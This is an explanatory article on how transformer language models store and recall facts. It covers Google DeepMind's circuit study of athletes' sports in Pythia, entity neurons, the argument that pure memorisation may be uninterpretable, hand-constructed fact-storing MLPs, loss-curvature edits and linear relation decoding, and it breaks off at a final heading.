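The team turned to the hash and lookup hypothesis because it predicts the dependence between layers. To look for the boundary between hashing and lookup, they trained a new probe after each layer of the simplified circuit, using 80% of the names for training and the rest for testing. They repeated this with ten random splits because the dataset was small.

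Accuracy rose fairly smoothly from about 50% on the summed names through the layers that were supposed to be hashing. Pure hashing can't explain this, because it would make the sport unreadable until the lookup began. Accuracy rose more sharply between layers 4 and 5, so layer 5 may specialise somewhat in lookup.

The early MLP layers also distinguish known athletes from unknown names, producing larger outputs for the athletes. To test this, the team paired all the single-token first and last names in their data and compared the known athletes with the other combinations. A few of the "unknown" combinations probably belong to real people, but spot checks suggested that this didn't matter much. The difference appears even in layer 1, which isn't part of the simplified lookup. The team thinks this layer helps the extraction heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete.

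Both findings contradict the strong version of hash and lookup and are roughly what we would expect from single-step detokenization. If neurons in every layer recognise known names and add their sports, the probe should improve gradually and known names should produce larger outputs. However, the strong version of single-step detokenization doesn't fit all the evidence either.

One prediction of hash and lookup did hold up. If a layer treats a name as the sum of its parts, its combined output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan should equal its combined output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team measured how far trained layers depart from this:

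|M(A) + M(B) − M(C) − M(D)| / |M(A) + M(B) − M(C′) − M(D′)|

M is the output of an MLP layer, and the vertical bars denote a vector's length. A and B are two known athletes, C and D are the names formed by swapping their surnames, and C′ and D′ are arbitrary unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the layer preserves the sum perfectly, while a ratio of 1 means Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no closer to the two players than random names are.

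Most of the layers scored 60–70%, with layer 2 slightly lower. The residual stream's score rose more slowly, from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. Any nonlinear layer will break up a sum to some extent, so the team also tested layers with randomly shuffled weights, which scored only 20–40%. Training has apparently made the layers better at separating names that share a token.

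This is good evidence that something like hashing happens, but poor evidence for hash and lookup in particular, because a layer that recognised Michael Jordan in a single step would also treat him differently from the sum of "Michael" and "Jordan". That explanation is less attractive because the result hardly changed when the team repeated the measurement by swapping the surnames of unknown people. The effect therefore doesn't seem to come only from recognising athletes.

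### The baseball neuron

Although most of the computation was spread out, the team found a few neurons with a recognisable role. The most notable was neuron 6045 in layer 5, or L5N6045, which responds to baseball players. For a randomly chosen baseball player and a randomly chosen athlete from another sport, there is an 89.3% chance that it is more active for the baseball player. (Statisticians call this measure ROC AUC, and guessing scores 50%.)

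The neuron also affects the model's answers. Through L16H20, it raises the score for baseball and lowers the score for football. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the probability of the correct answer for a typical baseball player from about 85% to 75%. Setting the neuron to zero raised the loss to 0.559, a probability of about 57%.

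This neuron partly amplifies what earlier layers have found, so it is not simply a stored entry for "plays baseball". Its input and output weights point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.456, compared with a typical value of about 0.02 for two random directions in Pythia's residual stream. Its input weights also overlap with the direction that L16H20 reads as baseball. When the team removed both overlaps, the neuron's score for detecting baseball players fell from 88.7% to 83%, so it relies mostly on something other than the baseball directions that it writes or that the head reads.

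It is still unknown what that something is, which is the main reason the neuron doesn't rescue the neuron-level account. The neuron can identify baseball players only because earlier layers have put their names into a suitable form, and the team set out to explain how those layers do this. The neuron also covers just one of the three sports, and the model still usually recognises baseball players without the neuron's normal signal.

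The neuron doesn't seem to be devoted to baseball either. In news articles it responded to baseball and sometimes to other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's write-up suggested that "goal" fits the neuron's role in lowering the score for American football, since the phrase is about soccer. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the response to "External".

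### An experiment that turned out to be uninformative

The baseball neuron seemed to allow a more direct test of hash and lookup. If the neuron looks athletes up, it should use information specific to each one, such as a signal for "is George Brett", whereas if it only amplifies, it should use a signal that baseball players share. The team therefore tried to remove everything an athlete's vector shared with other athletes' vectors.

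For each athlete, the researchers removed every part of the vector that could be written as a combination of the other 1,500 or so athletes' vectors. This eliminated about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. They then fed the remainder to the baseball neuron, which still distinguished baseball players from other athletes with a score of about 60%. This score was low but clearly above chance, so it looked like evidence that the neuron used information specific to each athlete.

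This procedure can fail to remove everything that baseball players share. Suppose the first of three coordinates means "plays baseball" and the other two are individual quirks. One player is (1, 1, 0) and another is (1, 0, 1). Removing the first player's direction from the second leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), so half of the shared baseball signal remains. Removing more players' directions would reduce it further, but much can remain when individual quirks are large compared with the shared signal.

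A neuron that only amplified a shared signal could therefore also have scored 60%. Because both explanations predict the same result, the team published the experiment as a warning. The error isn't obvious, since subtracting everything that other examples can explain seems like it should leave only what is unique.

### Newer evidence for single neurons

Athletes in Pythia may be an unfavourable case for finding meaningful neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven other models for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one entity. They gave each model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", then looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 popular entities.

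They tested these neurons by reversing the sign of their activations. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed this kind of test.

They also tried to make the model recall an entity that the prompt didn't mention. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector for entities, and activated one entity's neuron there. For 109 questions that the model could answer when the prompt included the name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%.

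This is much stronger evidence that single neurons matter than anything in the athlete study. A neuron that gives access to many facts about one person seems to fit hash and lookup about as well as it fits single-step detokenization. Under hash and lookup, an early neuron that responds to only one entity would give later layers a signal that doesn't overlap with the signals for similar names, and those layers could then look up each fact separately.

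The interventions were also very strong. Multiplying an activation by −3 not only removes a signal but pushes the model in the opposite direction. For the injections, Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each entity from a range reaching 200 times the normal shift from the average. The results show that one neuron can steer the model towards or away from an entity, but not that the model normally depends on that neuron alone.

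Some neurons may respond to a word rather than an entity. In the published list, Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and each pair ends in the same word. But most misspellings of "Barack Obama" shared a top neuron, as did the names for Paris in several languages, which wouldn't happen if each neuron responded to only one particular token. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other model families, and the study didn't include Pythia or focus on people with common first and last names. The study is a good reason to repeat the search on athletes, but it doesn't overturn the results in Pythia.

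### The weak version of hash and lookup

After testing the two hypotheses, Google DeepMind settled on a compromise that it calls partial hash and lookup. On this view, the early layers mostly separate names from one another but also add some information about the sport, and later layers add much more. The team had a theoretical reason to expect this. Even if training at some point produced layers that scrambled all names alike, further training would probably make them favour the names that the model needs to recognise.

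The weak version fits every result, largely because it rules out little. It allows the probe to improve gradually and known names to produce larger outputs, since the early layers may carry some information about the sport. Breaking up the sum of the names also supports it, but almost any nonlinear lookup would do that. The baseball neuron experiment was meant to distinguish lookup from amplification but couldn't.

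The hypothesis is testable only if it specifies in advance how much of the work is hashing. For example, it might predict that no more than a quarter of the probe's total improvement occurs before layer 5. A smooth improvement across layers could then count against it. Without such a limit, "mostly hashing" could describe both a circuit that does nearly all its lookup in the last two layers and one that does half of it in the first three.

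## Whether memorised facts can be explained at all

Both of Google DeepMind's hypotheses about MLP layers 2 to 6 failed in their strong forms. The team considered a more general explanation, that a network which has purely memorised a set of facts may have no internal steps people could understand. In that case, better experiments on the same neurons wouldn't help.

### The argument from memorisation

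The team calls a task pure memorisation if known examples don't help predict new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers, for example, does little to help predict which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Similarly, if someone colours points on a page by tossing a coin for each one, the colours of some points don't help predict the colours of others. If the colours instead form a checkerboard, we can predict a new point's colour from its neighbours.

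The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of feature. A microfeature describes a single example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature describes an input in general terms that apply to many examples, such as "first name is George" or, on the checkerboard, "lies in the top-left square". A macrofeature is relevant if it helps to determine the answer. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

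1. In a pure memorisation task, there are no relevant macrofeatures for the network to use. If there were, they would also help with new examples, and the task wouldn't be pure memorisation.

2. Each state inside the network therefore represents either an irrelevant macrofeature or some arbitrary combination of microfeatures.

3. To explain a network as a circuit, we need intermediate states that we can interpret as relevant features.

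Conclusion: The only complete explanation of such a network is a list of its inputs and outputs, in other words a lookup table.

Premise 1 covers only features that the network could use before it looks anything up. "Plays basketball" applies to many athletes, but it doesn't count because it is the answer being looked up. Pythia does carry irrelevant macrofeatures through the lookup. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the information that an athlete's first name is George remains through all five layers, but it reveals little about how the model finds the sport.

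The arbitrary combinations are easiest to see in a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. We can describe the neuron exactly as

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

with one term for every athlete. Now suppose this neuron adds its activation to the score for basketball, while another neuron, with activations of 1 for James and 4 for Judge, adds to the score for baseball. James gets 3 points for basketball and 1 for baseball, and Judge gets 1 and 4, so both answers are right. There needn't be any reason why the basketball neuron responds to Judge at all. Training only has to find numbers that make the totals come out right.

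We can describe any neuron by listing its activation for each input in a finite set, even if the network generalises. For a neuron in an image classifier, the list might cover 70,000 pictures. But "responds to a vertical edge on the left" may describe the same neuron in a few words and also predict its response to new pictures. According to the team, a neuron in a pure memorisation task has no such shorter description.

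### How well athletes' sports fit the argument

Many tasks fall between memorisation and generalisation. To form English plurals, a model can usually add "s", but it has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Google DeepMind calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb" and accepts that the rules might correspond to states that people can interpret.

Athletes' sports belong at least partly in this category. The linear probe on the summed name vectors got about 50% of athletes right, and the simplified circuit got 86%. If random guessing gets 33%, separate hints from the two names account for 17 of the circuit's 53 percentage points above guessing, or about a third. The model might also use the cultural origin of a name. The team set such hints aside because it didn't think they could explain how well the model does. That seems right, but it means the argument applies only to the remaining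 two-thirds or so.

One fact can also be used to predict another. Anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball, so a model that had already looked up the team could get the sport from a general rule. The argument excludes features that depend on facts the model has already looked up, but a real model could use them. Pythia shows little sign of doing this for Michael Jordan, since the neurons that mattered for one fact about him mostly didn't matter for the others.

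Premise 1 isn't quite true even when the labels are random, because small groups have patterns by chance. If ten athletes share a first name and three sports are equally common, there is about a 6% chance that at least seven of the ten play the same sport. A network could associate that name with the sport and memorise the exceptions. The rule would be useless for new athletes, but a person could still find it in the network and understand it. But chance patterns can't save much space, since no method can compress random labels on average. The network would still need to store most of the table entry by entry.

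### What the argument leaves open

The argument gives a good reason to think that no explanation of a pure memory can be much shorter than the table it stores, but it doesn't show that the table has to be unreadable. If a network had one neuron for each athlete, we could read off the name that activates each neuron and the sport it writes. Yona and colleagues' entity neurons come fairly close to this. Pythia's lookup is hard to read mainly because many athletes share the same neurons. This sharing comes from compression, which a network doesn't strictly need in order to memorise.

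The argument also leaves room to explain how a network organises its storage. The team's example is bagging, a method that combines many weak classifiers whose errors are largely unrelated. Suppose each neuron votes for one of two sports and is right 55% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of 101 neurons is right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of 1,001 more than 99.9%. If Pythia worked like this, we could explain why it is accurate and how much damage it can tolerate, even though no single neuron would mean anything.

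The Google DeepMind team saw two problems with this approach. Whenever it refuted one hypothesis about the organisation, it could move to a similar one that was harder to refute, and it knew no efficient way to search through them all. It was also unsure what anyone could do with the answer. The team then trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, which gave it control over all the data, but found no more structure in them than in Pythia. It left these experiments out of its write-up because the results were all negative.

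There is some evidence that memorising networks have properties a plain table lacks. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained image networks on randomised labels or pixels. Networks that learned the same random labels from different random starting weights made different predictions on new images, whereas networks that had learned to generalise tended to agree. So a table of the stored examples doesn't determine what a network does with other inputs. Attri and Guth also found that a network can need fewer presentations of each example when the dataset is larger, even if the examples share no structure. If a table's entries are independent, adding more wouldn't make any of them easier to learn.

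These results suggest that there is something to explain about how networks memorise, but that a detailed account of one network's memory might not fit another network trained on the same facts.

### Treating the lookup as a black box

Given this failure, Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLP layers as a black box that turns a name into a multi-token embedding, then studying what that embedding contains and how later layers use it. Researchers already treat the ordinary embedding table this way. They study which directions in the vector for "Jordan" carry meaning, but not how the model computes that vector, because the model just looks it up.

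Treating the lookup as a black box works only if its task is fairly limited. Describing a whole language model as a lookup table from texts to next words would be useless because there are so many possible texts, but the names of known entities form a much smaller set. The team also expected most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in later layers, which might be understandable even if the lookup isn't. They still counted the result as evidence against the ambition of reverse-engineering an entire model.

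Nanda later considered the results fairly negative but the lesson useful, and came to favour other methods, such as transcoders. A transcoder approximates an MLP layer using a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Nanda still thought highly of the circuit tracing, while admitting to bias, but felt that the project had taken too long and that few researchers had built on it.

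One reader of the write-up pointed to a purer case of memorisation than facts about athletes. Developers put random strings, called canary strings, into documents to detect whether a model has trained on them, and some models can reproduce these strings. No general feature could help a model do that. The reader hoped that dangerous reasoning would mostly happen in circuits that use memorised facts, so that we could understand the reasoning without understanding how the facts are stored. That approach is reasonable for working out what a model is planning, but it helps much less with working out what the model knows, because a probe finds only the facts that someone thinks to test for.

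### Building a memory by hand

Another way to explain storage is to construct a network that stores facts by a known method. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, treat each fact as a pair of vectors, a key and a value. The key might represent "France" and the value "Paris". An MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other value. A language model chooses its next word by a similar comparison.

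They use a gated MLP, a type common in recent models, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. One comes from a gate, which can switch the neuron off, and the other is a weighted sum of the inputs:

MLP(x) = D E (σ(Gx) ⊙ Ax)

Here G holds the gate weights, A holds the weights for the sums, and ⊙ multiplies the two results neuron by neuron. E adds up groups of neurons, and D turns those totals into the final output.

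In the simplest case, the network's weight matrix A can be read as a table, with first names as rows, surnames as columns, and each output stored with its sign flipped. Suppose each input has a 1 for the athlete's first name and a −1 for the surname, and we want an output of 5 for Tim Duncan. Each neuron has a gate that lets through only positive values of one name, so the Tim neuron is on and the Duncan neuron is off. In the Tim neuron's row of A, we set the weight for "Duncan" to −5, and the neuron computes 1 × (−5 × −1) = 5.

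The general method works for less convenient keys and has three steps:

1. Give each value a short code by multiplying its ideal output vector by a random matrix. Random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so the length of the code only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of values.

2. For each number in the code, choose the gate weights at random. Once the gates are fixed, the output depends linearly on A, so each fact gives one linear equation. Solve the equations together to find A.

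3. Use the same random matrix to expand the code into an output vector that is closest to the right value.

Each number in the code takes about two weights per fact, one in A and one in G, so the total grows with the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible values. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the answers contain that much information. For example, recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes about 2,400 bits.

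The method needs keys in general position, meaning they have no special linear relationships. Athletes' names break this condition in the simplified Pythia circuit because swapping two players' surnames leaves the sum of their vectors unchanged. The method also produces networks about 20 times larger than trained ones that store the same facts. Using training to set the weights within the same design reduces this to about four times.

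### Storing facts as a sum of memories

*MLPs are Hebbians* describes a simpler construction from the same research group, named after an old model of memory in which each association adds its own term to the weights. It starts with two random matrices, A and G, and turns each key k into a list of features:

φ(k) = Ak ⊙ Gk

The output weights are then a sum with one term per fact:

B = Σ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ

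Here kᵢ is the key of fact i and vᵢ is its value. There are no equations to solve, and adding a fact just means adding a term. When a query q arrives, the output is

MLP(q) = B φ(q) = Σ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ) · φ(q))

The network returns a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query. With enough neurons, this similarity is close to the square of the dot product between the key and the query. Squaring helps because it shrinks small dot products much more than large ones.

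For example, suppose the memory holds 1,500 athletes, with 500 in each sport. When we query it with Tim Duncan's key, his entry has a similarity of 1. Every other athlete's key has a dot product of 0.1 with his, so their similarity is 0.01. Basketball gets 1 point from Duncan and 4.99 from the other 499 players, or 5.99 in total. Baseball and football get 5 each. Basketball scores highest because of Duncan's entry, although most of the points come from the other athletes.

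Suppose 20 of the baseball players have keys more like Duncan's, with dot products of 0.3. Each contributes 0.09 instead of 0.01, so the total for baseball rises to 6.6 and the answer is wrong. The paper calls the right entry's contribution the signal and the contributions of all the other entries cross-talk. Cross-talk is worst when entries with similar keys have different values.

For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, *MLPs are Hebbians* proves that the right value beats every other value by at least

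1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the length of each key, and C a constant. This stays above zero as long as m × d grows in proportion to F log F. Since the number of weights, W, is proportional to m × d, the network can store a number of facts proportional to W / log W, which is the best possible rate. If the keys or values cluster together, as they do in language models, the network needs more weights.

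The best version of this construction needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained network. Inside a small transformer, it needs at most three times as many. The right value has to score clearly higher than the others there, because attention delivers a slightly inaccurate copy of the key. Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off in their own networks. Those that stored more facts were harder for the surrounding transformer to use, apparently because small changes in the input changed their outputs more sharply.

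### Whether equal capacity means equal mechanism

These constructions explain how an MLP could store facts as efficiently as language models seem to, but it is much less clear that language models store them this way. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their approach as "constructive, rather than mechanistic" and list storage in pretrained models as an open question. They have so far analysed only single-layer transformers.

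The same paper group also proves that any MLP, including a trained one, is equivalent to a Hebbian memory once we correct for correlations between its features. This sounds like the missing link, but it establishes less than it seems to. Take F inputs xᵢ, and let S be the average of φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. If S is invertible, then

(1/F) Σ MLP(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(q) = B S S⁻¹ φ(q) = B φ(q)

This holds for every choice of B, including random weights that store no facts. It is a useful way to rewrite an MLP, much like calling its weights keys and values, but it doesn't show whether training built a memory of this kind. S is invertible only if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, so the 1,500 athletes wouldn't be enough for one of Pythia's layers.

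A public challenge in 2026 showed that two networks can both store facts efficiently but in very different ways. The organisers asked people to write the weights of a small network by hand, without training, so that it stored as many facts as a trained one. The network takes two tokens as input and must output the label that the organisers chose at random for that pair. It has a single layer of neurons without gates, and fewer neurons than possible tokens.

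The organisers' own solution gives each label a set of neurons, and these sets overlap. They choose the input weights so that every neuron in the right label's set stays at zero. Each active neuron lowers the scores of the labels whose sets contain it, so the right label scores exactly zero and any wrong label with an active neuron scores below zero. When the networks had to get only 90% of facts right, a trained network stored about 9.7 times as many facts as this solution. The ratio fell to 3.5 when the organisers kept their input weights and trained the output weights.

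AI agents soon did much better. They found hand-coded weights that stored about as many facts as the trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. The organisers then had the agents look for weights that also resemble those of trained networks, because matching their capacity hadn't explained how the trained networks work. The organisers' own solution, for example, marks the right label with inactive neurons, while trained networks seem to mark it with active ones. If the layer has one more neuron than there are tokens, another design can store a label for every possible pair with only two active neurons per fact, though the organisers doubt that training would ever produce it.

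The number of facts a network can store is weak evidence about how it stores them, because the limit comes from the amount of information in the facts. Two good compression programs can produce files of nearly the same size by different methods. The number of facts stored after training also depends on the training procedure. In one version of the challenge network, training never stored more than 504 facts, but the network stored 672 when a participant gave it weights from a similar network.

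Comparing mistakes would be more informative. Under the Hebbian account, a network should forget Tim Duncan's sport first if many athletes with similar keys play something else, while a different design might fail on other athletes. Researchers could overload a trained network with facts and check which ones it loses. They could run a similar test on Pythia by checking whether it is less confident about an athlete's sport when the athletes whose names have the most similar vectors play other sports.

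### Finding memorised content by loss curvature

Researchers may also be able to find where a trained model stores memorised content without explaining any single fact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues do this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) by measuring how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in its weights. The loss has high curvature in a given direction if it rises steeply when the weights move that way.

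The loss on a single memorised example usually has high curvature, because a small change to the weights can break the exact answer. The relationship reverses when we average over many examples. Suppose one weight direction supports only one memorised sentence out of 1,000 examples. Moving along it raises the loss on that sentence by 100 and doesn't change the loss on the others, so the average rises by 0.1. Moving the same distance along a direction that supports grammar raises the loss on every example by 1, so the average rises by 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for memorised content.

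Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix into components that read from one direction and write to another:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

Here vⱼ is the direction a component reads, uᵢ is the direction it writes, and Cᵢⱼ is its strength. The method estimates each component's curvature by multiplying how strongly typical inputs point along vⱼ by how sensitive the loss is to changes along uᵢ, then removes the components with the lowest curvature.

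They first tested this on an image network that had learned random labels for 10% of its training pictures, which is close to pure memorisation. After the edit, the network gave the memorised label for 3.5% of those pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. So in this network, the method separated memorised labels from general knowledge quite well.

In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, they edited three MLP layers (23 to 25) and compared accuracy before and after:

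| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The model could still understand questions and find answers in a text, but it had lost some of the answers in its weights. This contrast is the most relevant result for recall, and it supports part of Google DeepMind's argument because it suggests that factual recall relies on weights that few other inputs need. But most facts survived an edit that removed nearly all verbatim recitation, so the model doesn't seem to store facts in quite the same way as memorised passages.

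The loss was also uneven: accuracy barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. One explanation is that the model stores common facts in a more general form. A simpler one is that average curvature partly measures how often the model uses a direction. If thousands of training passages mention that Paris is the capital of France, the weights for that fact will have fairly high curvature even if the model learned it by rote.

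Goodfire's summary of its research, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, reports that the edit can be heavy-handed and miss some memorised examples. The researchers chose which layers to edit by how well the edit suppressed memorised text, so the results don't show that facts are stored in layers 23 to 25. Removing weights there could disrupt the extraction of a fact that the model looked up in a much earlier layer.

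### Reading facts from an entity's output weights

Beckmann offers a way to read individual facts from weights, if researchers can first identify the features. If a layer has a feature for Michael Jordan, the weights leading out of it show what the model adds when that feature is active, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". This can also work under superposition, because a feature spread across many neurons still has a direction, and multiplying that direction by the layer's output weights gives the facts it adds.

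This account is consistent with the argument from memorisation. In this account, the facts still form a table, and the entity features are labels for its rows. It doesn't explain how the model gets from "Michael" and "Jordan" to the Michael Jordan feature, which is the step Google DeepMind couldn't explain.

It is also hard to decide when a layer is recalling something. We can describe any multiplication by a weight matrix as inputs retrieving stored outputs or as outputs combining several inputs, because the arithmetic is the same. Beckmann suggests distinguishing the two by the share of an output feature's total incoming weight that comes from its largest input. A share near 1 would indicate recall, and a share near 0 combination.

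That measure would misclassify the athlete task. If 500 basketball players each have their own feature, with equal weights into "plays basketball", the largest share is 1/500, even though the layer is purely a table of facts. Beckmann mentions a variant that would solve this by multiplying each weight by the feature's activation on a particular prompt. On a prompt about Michael Jordan, only his feature would be active, so the largest share would be 1. Beckmann proposes the measure for researchers to test and doesn't apply it to a trained model.

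## Testing the account on other relations and prompts

The Google DeepMind team conjectured that models recall simple facts about other named entities in the same three steps they use to recall athletes' sports. The team allowed for exceptions when a question takes several steps of reasoning or a fact has a richer or more hierarchical structure. They didn't say what would count as a hierarchical fact, so that exception is hard to test, but there is a fair amount of evidence on the rest of the conjecture.

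### Other relations

If the conjecture is right, a linear map should be able to read many attributes besides sport from the last token of a name. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. Of these, 26 were factual, and the others covered common sense, language and social biases. Let s be the vector at the last token of the entity's name in some intermediate layer, and let F(s) be the final vector that the model computes from it at the end of the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues approximated F with

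F(s) ≈ βWs + b

Here W describes how the output changes when s changes slightly, and b is a constant vector. β is a number above 1 that corrects for W's tendency to underestimate these changes. The researchers found W and b by calculating the model's slope at eight example entities and averaging the results, so they didn't have to train a probe.

The method is easier to follow with single numbers instead of vectors. Suppose F(s) = 4s − s²/4. At s = 2 the output is 7 and the slope is 3, so the tangent line is 3s + 1. At s = 4 the output is 12 and the slope is 2, so the tangent line is 2s + 4. The average of the two lines is 2.5s + 2.5. With β set to 1, this line predicts 10 for a new entity with s = 3, while the true output is 9.75. The approximation works because F bends only slightly between the examples.

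For 48% of the relations, the map's top token matched GPT-J's own answer for most entities. The map did worst when the answers were names of people or companies. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method tested matched those answers more than 6% of the time.

Where the map works, the model seems to use the information that the map extracts. Hernandez and colleagues inverted the formula to find the change in s that should produce a different answer. For example, they could calculate how to alter the vector for Miles Davis so that GPT-J would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". These edits tended to succeed for the relations where the map was accurate (correlation 0.84). The map also did much worse on the raw embedding of a name than on the name's vector in a later layer, as we would expect if the early layers look up the attributes.

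The failure on chief executives is a problem for the multi-token embedding hypothesis, which requires attributes to be readable by linear projection. GPT-J might store the executive's name at the company's last token in a form that no linear map can read, or it might look up the name somewhere else. Recall of chief executives was also among the most impaired when Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature weights from OLMo-2 7B. Although the models differ, both results suggest that this relation works differently from relations such as a country's capital.

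Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B. The linear map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. To find out why, they measured which words the model was likely to produce after a neutral prompt such as "Michael Jordan is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. Across 28 relations, the map tended to work better when the model's answer ranked higher among these words (a correlation of 0.74).

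This suggests that the linear map works for facts that are prominent in the model's representation of an entity. To check prominence separately, Rohweder and colleagues had the model write freely about each entity. The text included the right sport for 69% of athletes but the right father for only 11% of people. Sport ranked second of the 14 relations they checked this way, behind the country a city is in. Sport, the relation Google DeepMind chose, was therefore favourable for finding attributes that a probe can read.

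High scores can also mislead when there are few possible answers. The map scored well on the universities that people attended, but for 54 of 91 people the model's answer was "University", the first token of many universities' names.

Some errors occurred before the model extracted a fact. For the actor Barry Sobel, the readout's top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", apparently because the model associated the surname with the rabbi Henry Sobel. With obscure people, the last few tokens of a name seem to dominate. This problem would rarely have arisen in the athlete study, because it kept only athletes whose sport the model gave with confidence.

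### Several mechanisms for one answer

Rohweder and colleagues also tested the formula's two terms separately. For 24 athletes, they kept the constant b from the sport relation but took the term βWs from a different relation, the position an athlete plays. The formula still gave the right sport for 21 athletes, compared with 22 when both terms came from the sport relation. With the constant alone, it was right for only 6. The constant seems to supply the kind of answer the question requires, while the other term supplies the model's stored information about the person, largely regardless of the question.

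Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a similar division among the components of Pythia 2.8B. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much it took from the entity's tokens and how much from the relation's. They found four mechanisms that add to the answer's score at the final token:

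- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and extract facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to words such as "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whichever building the prompt mentions.
- Mixed heads attend to both. One of them, L23H22, added 0.96 to "Italy" from the entity's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's.
- MLP layers at the final token also raise many countries, without favouring the right one.

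The right answer wins because it is the one that all four mechanisms support. With some made-up scores, the sum might look like this:

| Mechanism | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Pythia's actual ranking is consistent with this. Its top three tokens for the Colosseum prompt are "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". Albania is a country, as the prompt asks for, but not the one the Colosseum is in, and Rome is the city where it stands.

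Subject heads extract the kind of fact they specialise in even when the prompt asks for something else. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head that specialises in sports still raises the score of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that attended to the entity more when the prompt matched their speciality, and all of these dealt with countries. So in most of these cases the model extracts several attributes from the entity's representation and relies on the other mechanisms to favour the right one, rather than selecting only the requested attribute, as Geva and colleagues' account suggests it does.

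A study of one relation can't detect this, because when every prompt is about an athlete's sport, a head that always extracts the sport looks the same as a head that extracts whichever attribute the question is about. L16H20, the most important head in the athlete circuit, is one of Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads.

Because the athlete study only compared three sports with one another, it also missed components that raise all three equally. Chughtai and colleagues instead measured the loss on the correct answer, which depends on the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary. On sport prompts, removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the loss by 17%, which lowers a typical probability for the correct answer from about 51% to 45%. Removing the MLP layers' direct contribution raised the loss by 483%, which lowers that probability from about 51% to about 2%.

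L16H20 still matters despite these figures, because relation heads and MLP layers narrow the answer down to sports but can't distinguish basketball from baseball. Mixed heads can replace some of what the subject heads contribute, and L16H20 also passes the sport on to later heads, an effect that this ablation leaves intact. But explaining why Pythia outputs "basketball", and not just why it scores "basketball" above "baseball", requires all four mechanisms. Across the dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%.

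The boundaries between the kinds of head are somewhat arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if it takes at least ten times as much from the entity as from the relation, and they acknowledge that the mixed category is fuzzy. The dataset is also small, with between 6 and 15 entities per relation, and mostly limited to answers from well-defined categories such as countries, cities and sports. A component can easily make every plausible answer in such a category more likely at once, but it is harder to see how a relation head could do that for the names of people's fathers.

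Chughtai and colleagues treated the MLP layers as a single unit. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for individual neurons in Llama 2 models that respond to a relation regardless of the entity. Deactivating one relation's neurons made the models worse at recalling facts with that relation. The effect came from many neurons together, and some neurons contributed to several relations, including ones with little in common. Deactivating one relation's neurons sometimes improved recall for another, possibly because those neurons had been raising the scores of the wrong kind of answer.

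### Other wording

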